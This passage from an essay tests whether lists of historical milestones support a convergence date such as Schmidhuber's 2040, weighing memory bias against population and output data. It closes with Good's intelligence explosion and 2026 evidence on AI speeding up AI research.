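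The burst fell below the constant level after about two weeks in the news and two and a half weeks on Twitter, and after 31 to 36 days it made up only a quarter of the total. From then on attention was almost flat, so each doubling of time received nearly twice as much attention as the one before. Attention fell too fast to fit the memory rule in the first weeks and too slowly afterwards.

So the measurements establish that collective attention fades, but none shows the shape that the memory rule requires. They don't refute the rule either, because they all cover months or decades rather than millennia. Even the step from years to days needs a new formula. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) introduces one for daily Wikipedia page views after major events, on the grounds that the yearly pattern would not apply. And how attention to a song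 or a dead celebrity fades may have little to do with how historians choose what goes in a chapter.

### Lost evidence and real acceleration

Missing evidence, as well as forgetting, makes the distant past look empty. Wood rots, sites erode, and before about 3100 BC nobody wrote anything down. In 2009, Todd Surovell and colleagues estimated how quickly geological evidence disappears by comparing dated volcanic deposits on land with the eruptions recorded in a Greenland ice core. Their curve implies that a deposit 40,000 years old is about 40 percent as likely to be found as one 20,000 years old. Under the memory rule, it would be 50 percent. If archaeological finds disappear at a similar rate, lost evidence alone could make known prehistoric events thin out about as fast as they do in Schmidhuber's list.

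Lost evidence is a different bias from selective memory. A historian can correct for selective memory by applying the same standard of importance to every century, but this won't recover a bow that rotted away. However, lost evidence explains very little of the crowding of milestones in the last 500 years, because no event on the scale of the French Revolution has disappeared for lack of documents. If that crowding is an illusion, selective memory must explain it.

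The pattern may also be partly real. The number of milestones per year on a list is the rate at which important events happened multiplied by the share of them that people remember, and we can't separate the two from the list alone.

Real acceleration and biased memory can therefore both be true, though not both at full strength. If important events really followed the halving series and people also forgot according to the memory rule, each doubling of age would hold half as many remembered events as the one after it, just as under the 1/*n* rule. A full count of remembered events could in principle detect this, but Schmidhuber's list can't, because he chose only one event per doubling.

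### Lists from earlier centuries

The decisive test is whether lists written in earlier centuries converge near their own dates. If the halving series is real and memory is unbiased, the date of writing shouldn't matter. An unbiased historian in 1525 would have listed milestones near 520 BC, AD 760 and 1400. The last interval is 640 years, and because the remaining intervals of a halving series add up to the last one, the list would converge in 2040. Under the memory rule, the same historian's list would converge in about 1525, or a few decades later under the softened version. Old lists are a far better test than new ones because the two predictions are some 500 years apart for a list written in 1525, but only 34 years apart for one written in 2006.

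The *Chart of Biography*, published in 1765 by the English chemist and theologian Joseph Priestley, is a better candidate than Schmidhuber's historian, who is invented, or Adams, who had too few events. It shows about 2,000 famous lives on an evenly spaced time scale. Priestley remarked on how crowded the arts and sciences became in the chart's last two centuries, and he took this as assurance that knowledge would keep growing.

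Real progress could explain that crowding as well as memory could, but the two explanations imply different amounts of it. The rate of events in 1765 should be about 1.7 times the rate in 1565 on a halving series that ends in 2040, and nearly eight times under the softened memory rule with *s* = 30. A count of names per decade would help to distinguish the two explanations, after allowing for people who were still alive in 1765 or not yet famous.

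A fair test would use general histories written for other purposes, from several centuries and preferably several cultures. It would count the events or pages they give to each doubling of age. Lists by authors who already believed that the end was near would bias the result, as would chronicles that divide history into biblical ages.

If later milestone lists gave later convergence dates, such lists would be useless for dating Omega, including the one that gives 2040. History might still be speeding up, but the evidence would have to come from quantities that don't depend on anyone's memory. If lists from 1525, 1765 and 1909 all gave convergence dates in the middle of the 21st century, memory would be a poor explanation, and Schmidhuber's pattern would deserve much more attention than it has had.

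## Other arguments that history is speeding up toward a date

Researchers have extrapolated world population and economic output, neither of which depends on anyone's memory, to dates in this century. Other authors reached similar dates from lists of milestones, which, like Schmidhuber's, depend on someone's choice of important events. Only the population and output data can show acceleration that doesn't come from how events were chosen, so the close agreement between the dates doesn't mean that each confirms the others.

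### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

Kurzweil expected critics to say he had picked events to suit his forecast, so in *The Singularity Is Near* he pooled fifteen lists of events from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the biochemist Paul Boyer. For each event, he plotted the time until the next event against the event's age, both on logarithmic scales. The points from all fifteen lists fell in a band around a straight line.

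Pooling the lists does not answer Schmidhuber's objection that these historians are all contemporary. Suppose each of fifteen compilers misjudges a given century's share of events by about 30 percent, some too high and some too low. The average of their lists will be off by only about 30/√15, or 8 percent. But if all fifteen also overrate the twentieth century by a factor of three because they lived in it, the average will overrate it by a factor of three too, and adding more such lists will not reduce that error.

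Kurzweil also published a single chart of "canonical milestones", which he took from Modis, the forecaster whose list starts near the Big Bang. Modis had consulted Sagan, Boyer, the *Britannica* and the museum too, so his chart isn't a separate check on the fifteen lists. He counts back from the year 2000:

| Years before 2000 | Modis's milestone |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | Milky Way, first stars |
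| 4 billion | Earth, first life |
| 2 billion | Cells with nuclei, sex, oxygen in the air |
| 1 billion | Multicellular life |
| 430 million | Cambrian explosion, land plants, first reptiles |
| 210 million | Mammals, birds, dinosaurs |
| 139 million | Flowering plants |
| 54.6 million | Primates; asteroid impact, end of the dinosaurs |
| 28.5 million | First hominids |
| 16.5 million | First orang-utans |
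| 5.1 million | Human and chimpanzee lines split |
| 2.2 million | Stone tools, *Homo erectus* |
| 555,000 | *Homo sapiens* |
| 325,000 | Domestication of fire |
| 200,000 | Human DNA types diverge |
| 105,700 | Modern humans, burial of the dead |
| 35,800 | Rock art |
| 19,200 | Techniques for starting fire |
| 11,000 | Agriculture |
| 4,907 | Wheel, writing, Egypt and Mesopotamia |
| 2,437 | Greek democracy, Buddha |
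| 1,440 | Zero and decimals, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests |
| 539 | Renaissance, printing, New World, scientific method |
| 225 | Steam engine, American and French revolutions |
| 100 | Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes |
| 50 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, Second World War, Sputnik |
| 5 | Internet, human genome |

Modis's entries are as loosely dated as Schmidhuber's entry for 1400. The dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, but Modis places their end more than 11 million years later, in the same entry as the primates. His entry at 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion, which happened roughly 100 million years earlier, with the first reptiles, which appeared roughly 100 million years later.

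Modis doesn't expect a singularity. He treats each milestone as a jump in complexity and defines its importance as the size of the jump multiplied by the length of the calm that follows. He assumes that all milestones are equally important, so a jump followed by half as long a calm must have been twice as large. The resulting curve looks like both an exponential and the lower half of an S-curve, which is steepest in the middle and then levels off. Modis prefers the S-curve because growth in nature runs into limits. He puts the steepest point around 2000, so milestones should now start to come further apart.

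Modis's general point about limits is sound, but his list of milestones can't support the date. He calculates the size of each jump from the interval after it, so his curve reflects only the spacing of the milestones. Up to its midpoint, an S-curve also fits past data about as well as curves that never level off.

### Two lists and one equation

Kurzweil called the acceleration on his charts exponential, the same misnomer that Schmidhuber uses, and never calculated a convergence date from them. The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev later did. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided one year by the time from each milestone to the next, which gives a rate of milestones per year, and fitted the equation

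*y* = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*),

where *y* is the rate in year *t* and *t*\* is the convergence date. He did the same for a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled, which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. The exponent in the table is the power to which the best fit raises *t*\* − *t*. An exponent of 1 means an exact hyperbola. R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for.

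| List | Milestones | *C* | Exponent | Convergence date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as Kurzweil used it | 27 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 20 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev had doubted both lists and still has many complaints about their choice of events and their dates. The match persuaded him because Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other. The later version of his paper, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, shows that they had no sources in common. Modis used only Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references are by Russian scientists. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev concludes that both lists must reflect a real regularity.

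Modis and Panov chose almost entirely different events and still got the same curve, but the curve may come from the way people space out a list. Anyone who covers four billion years in twenty steps has to take huge steps at the start and tiny ones at the end. The time to the next milestone is then always a fair fraction of the time left, so the rate roughly follows a hyperbola. Twenty events scattered at random on a logarithmic scale, from four billion years ago to a few decades ago, would give an R² of about 0.97 in a fit on logarithmic scales. The higher values for the real lists show that Modis and Panov spaced their events more evenly than chance would, as a careful compiler tends to do.

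The constant *C* gives Schmidhuber less support than it first seems to, because it depends mainly on the number of milestones in a list. If each milestone is *r* times as far from the convergence date as the one before, then *C* = 1/(1 − *r*). Schmidhuber's halving series has *C* = 2 exactly, and Modis's 2.054 corresponds to a ratio of 0.51. Panov's 1.886 corresponds to 0.47, or nearer 0.4 after allowing for his exponent, which matters over billions of years. Modis's list takes 26 steps to get from ten billion years to a few decades before 2029, which requires an average ratio of about 0.47. With 14 milestones over the same span, the average would have been about 0.22, close to the ratio of one quarter in Schmidhuber's later list.

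The agreement between 2029 and 2027 is also less impressive than it looks. Modis's final four entries fall in 1775, 1900, 1950 and 1995. Schmidhuber's 2040 came from adding the last interval to the last event, and the same sum for each consecutive pair of Modis's entries gives 2025, 2000 and 2040. Korotayev reports that Panov got 2004 from his own list by another method, so the change of method moved the date for that list by 23 years, to 2027. Panov did his calculation between 2003 and 2005, so the memory rule would also predict a date of about 2004.

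Korotayev reads the date, around 2029, as a sign that the old pattern is near its end, and doesn't expect an explosion then. He thinks the long slowdown began a few decades ago. He also notes that Sergey Grinchenko, working from another such list in 2001, found a convergence date of 1981 and treated the years since as a period of deceleration. Korotayev takes the idea of a turning point from world population, which followed the same equation and then departed from it. The fitted hyperbola doesn't imply a turning point, because it rises right up to *t*\*.

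### World population and 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Their formula for world population had the same form as Korotayev's equation, with an exponent of 0.99 and a convergence date of 2026.87. That date has now passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion.

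For a hyperbola *N* = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*), the yearly increase is

d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*,

so twice as many people add four times as many people per year. In the usual explanation, more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food keeps more people alive. The economist Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 on regions that rising seas had cut off from each other about 12,000 years ago. If numbers drive invention, the largest regions should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the Old World was ahead of the Americas, the Americas were ahead of Australia, and Australia was ahead of Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island the inhabitants had died out. Five regions make a small sample, but Kremer didn't have to decide which events in history were important.

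Korotayev uses a rounded version of the formula, with *C* at 215 billion and *t*\* at 2027. The table compares its results with standard population estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 30.7 | 7.9 |
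| 2025 | 107.5 | 8.2 |

The curve fit population growth for nearly five centuries, then failed within a few decades. Von Foerster's group allowed an error of about five and a half years on the date, though no date in that range would make the formula fit. Population growth peaked at over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. Food didn't run out, but people chose to have smaller families as they became richer and better educated and fewer of their children died. Technology kept improving and raising output, but the extra output no longer led to more births.

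Before that, the acceleration was real. The demographers Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones put world population at 265 million in the year 1000, 425 million in 1500, 900 million in 1800 and 1,625 million in 1900. These figures imply annual growth of about 0.09 percent in the first period, 0.25 percent in the second and 0.6 percent in the third. The growth rate would still rise from each period to the next if any one of the population figures were off by 20 percent.

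Hyperbolic population growth is a possible cause of Schmidhuber's pattern that has nothing to do with memory. Suppose major events happen in proportion to the number of people alive. Population grew 3.8-fold between 1500 and 1900, and the rate of events in a halving series that ends in 2040 grows 3.9-fold over the same years. The assumption is crude, since education, wealth and access to other people's ideas matter too. But if it is even roughly right, the milestones should have stopped following the halving series when population stopped following its hyperbola. Population grew 2.8-fold from 1960 to 2026, while the rate of events would have had to grow 5.7-fold to stay on the halving series. If population levelled off, the rate of events would too, and there would be no Omega.

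### World output

World output has grown faster than population, because output per person has grown too. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. By his later, rounded figures, output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial economy.

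The acceleration in Hanson's account comes from the jumps between these modes. Within each mode growth is only exponential, so there is no convergence date. Farming growth was about 280 times as fast as hunting growth, and industrial growth was 60 times as fast as farming growth. Hanson considered another jump of similar size, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Each earlier mode had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next began, so he thought a new mode might appear within the century. He said that the data only "weakly" suggest this, and two past jumps could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

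David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a smooth curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and random shocks push it up or down. Output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures. Roodman doesn't believe output can be infinite, but he takes the result as a warning that the world economy may be less stable than its recent steady growth suggests. When he adds natural resources that can run out, the model can also end in collapse.

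Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve both fit the record reasonably well because the early part of the record is so unreliable. Nobody measured output in 3000 BC, so economists estimate it by guessing the population and assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Published estimates of world population run from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from 170 to 400 million for AD 1. Depending on which ends of those ranges one picks, population doubled every 1,200 years or every 2,400 years between those dates.

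The population hyperbola gives about 18 million people for 10,000 BC, which is above the range of estimates for that date, and 106 million for AD 1, which is below the range for that date. Growth must therefore have been faster than the curve before AD 1 and slower for a long time afterwards. This fits Hanson's jumps better than a single smooth acceleration, but the data are too rough to settle the question.

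Recent data are much better, and they don't follow a hyperbola. World output grew by nearly 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and has grown by roughly 3 percent since. Korotayev describes output before 1973 with a squared hyperbola, *C*/(*t*\* − *t*)², in which the growth rate is 2/(*t*\* − *t*). If *t*\* were 2047, Roodman's median year, the economy would have grown by 7 percent in 2019 and would be growing by more than 9 percent a year now.

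Most explanations of the slowdown start with the number of researchers, which can't grow much faster than the population forever. New ideas also seem to take more work to find than old ones did. If machines could do the research, output could again be turned into more researchers by building more machines. Several economists regard this as the most plausible way for hyperbolic growth to return.

### The intelligence explosion

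The statistician I. J. Good made a version of that argument in 1965 without any data on growth. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument depends on a mechanism, so it would be just as strong if the great events of history had been evenly spaced. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept merging it with Kurzweil's accelerating change, although neither idea implies the other. Schmidhuber also merges them, using his self-improving machines as the mechanism for Omega and the spacing of past events to get its date.

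Whether the mechanism leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Let *A* stand for the ability of the machines and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ.

If *p* is above 1, ability reaches infinity at a finite date, as population does in von Foerster's formula, where *p* is 2. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, because good ideas run out faster than the machines improve, growth is slower than exponential. One can estimate *p* only by studying AI research itself, not from the past spacing of milestones.

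Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through what such a feedback loop would need. AI capability depends on the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if it matters as much as their labour, AI has to speed up that labour by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easy ideas then run out sooner, so keeping up the doubled pace takes an even larger speedup, perhaps tenfold by now. If the gains compound despite this, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year; otherwise, the same model gives a temporary burst.

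Evidence from 2026 on whether the loop has started is mixed. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining the AI company's internal data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI probably accounts for some 80 percent of the current speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). By late November its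 chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures since 2023, but several different curves fit well enough that the researchers can't determine a precise growth rate. These findings matter greatly for Good's argument, but they cover only a few years of one technology and don't test the milestone pattern. AI could double the pace of research at Anthropic even if the gaps between farming, writing and printing had never halved, and a halving series with its next step in 2030 doesn't require any particular lab to speed up in 2026.
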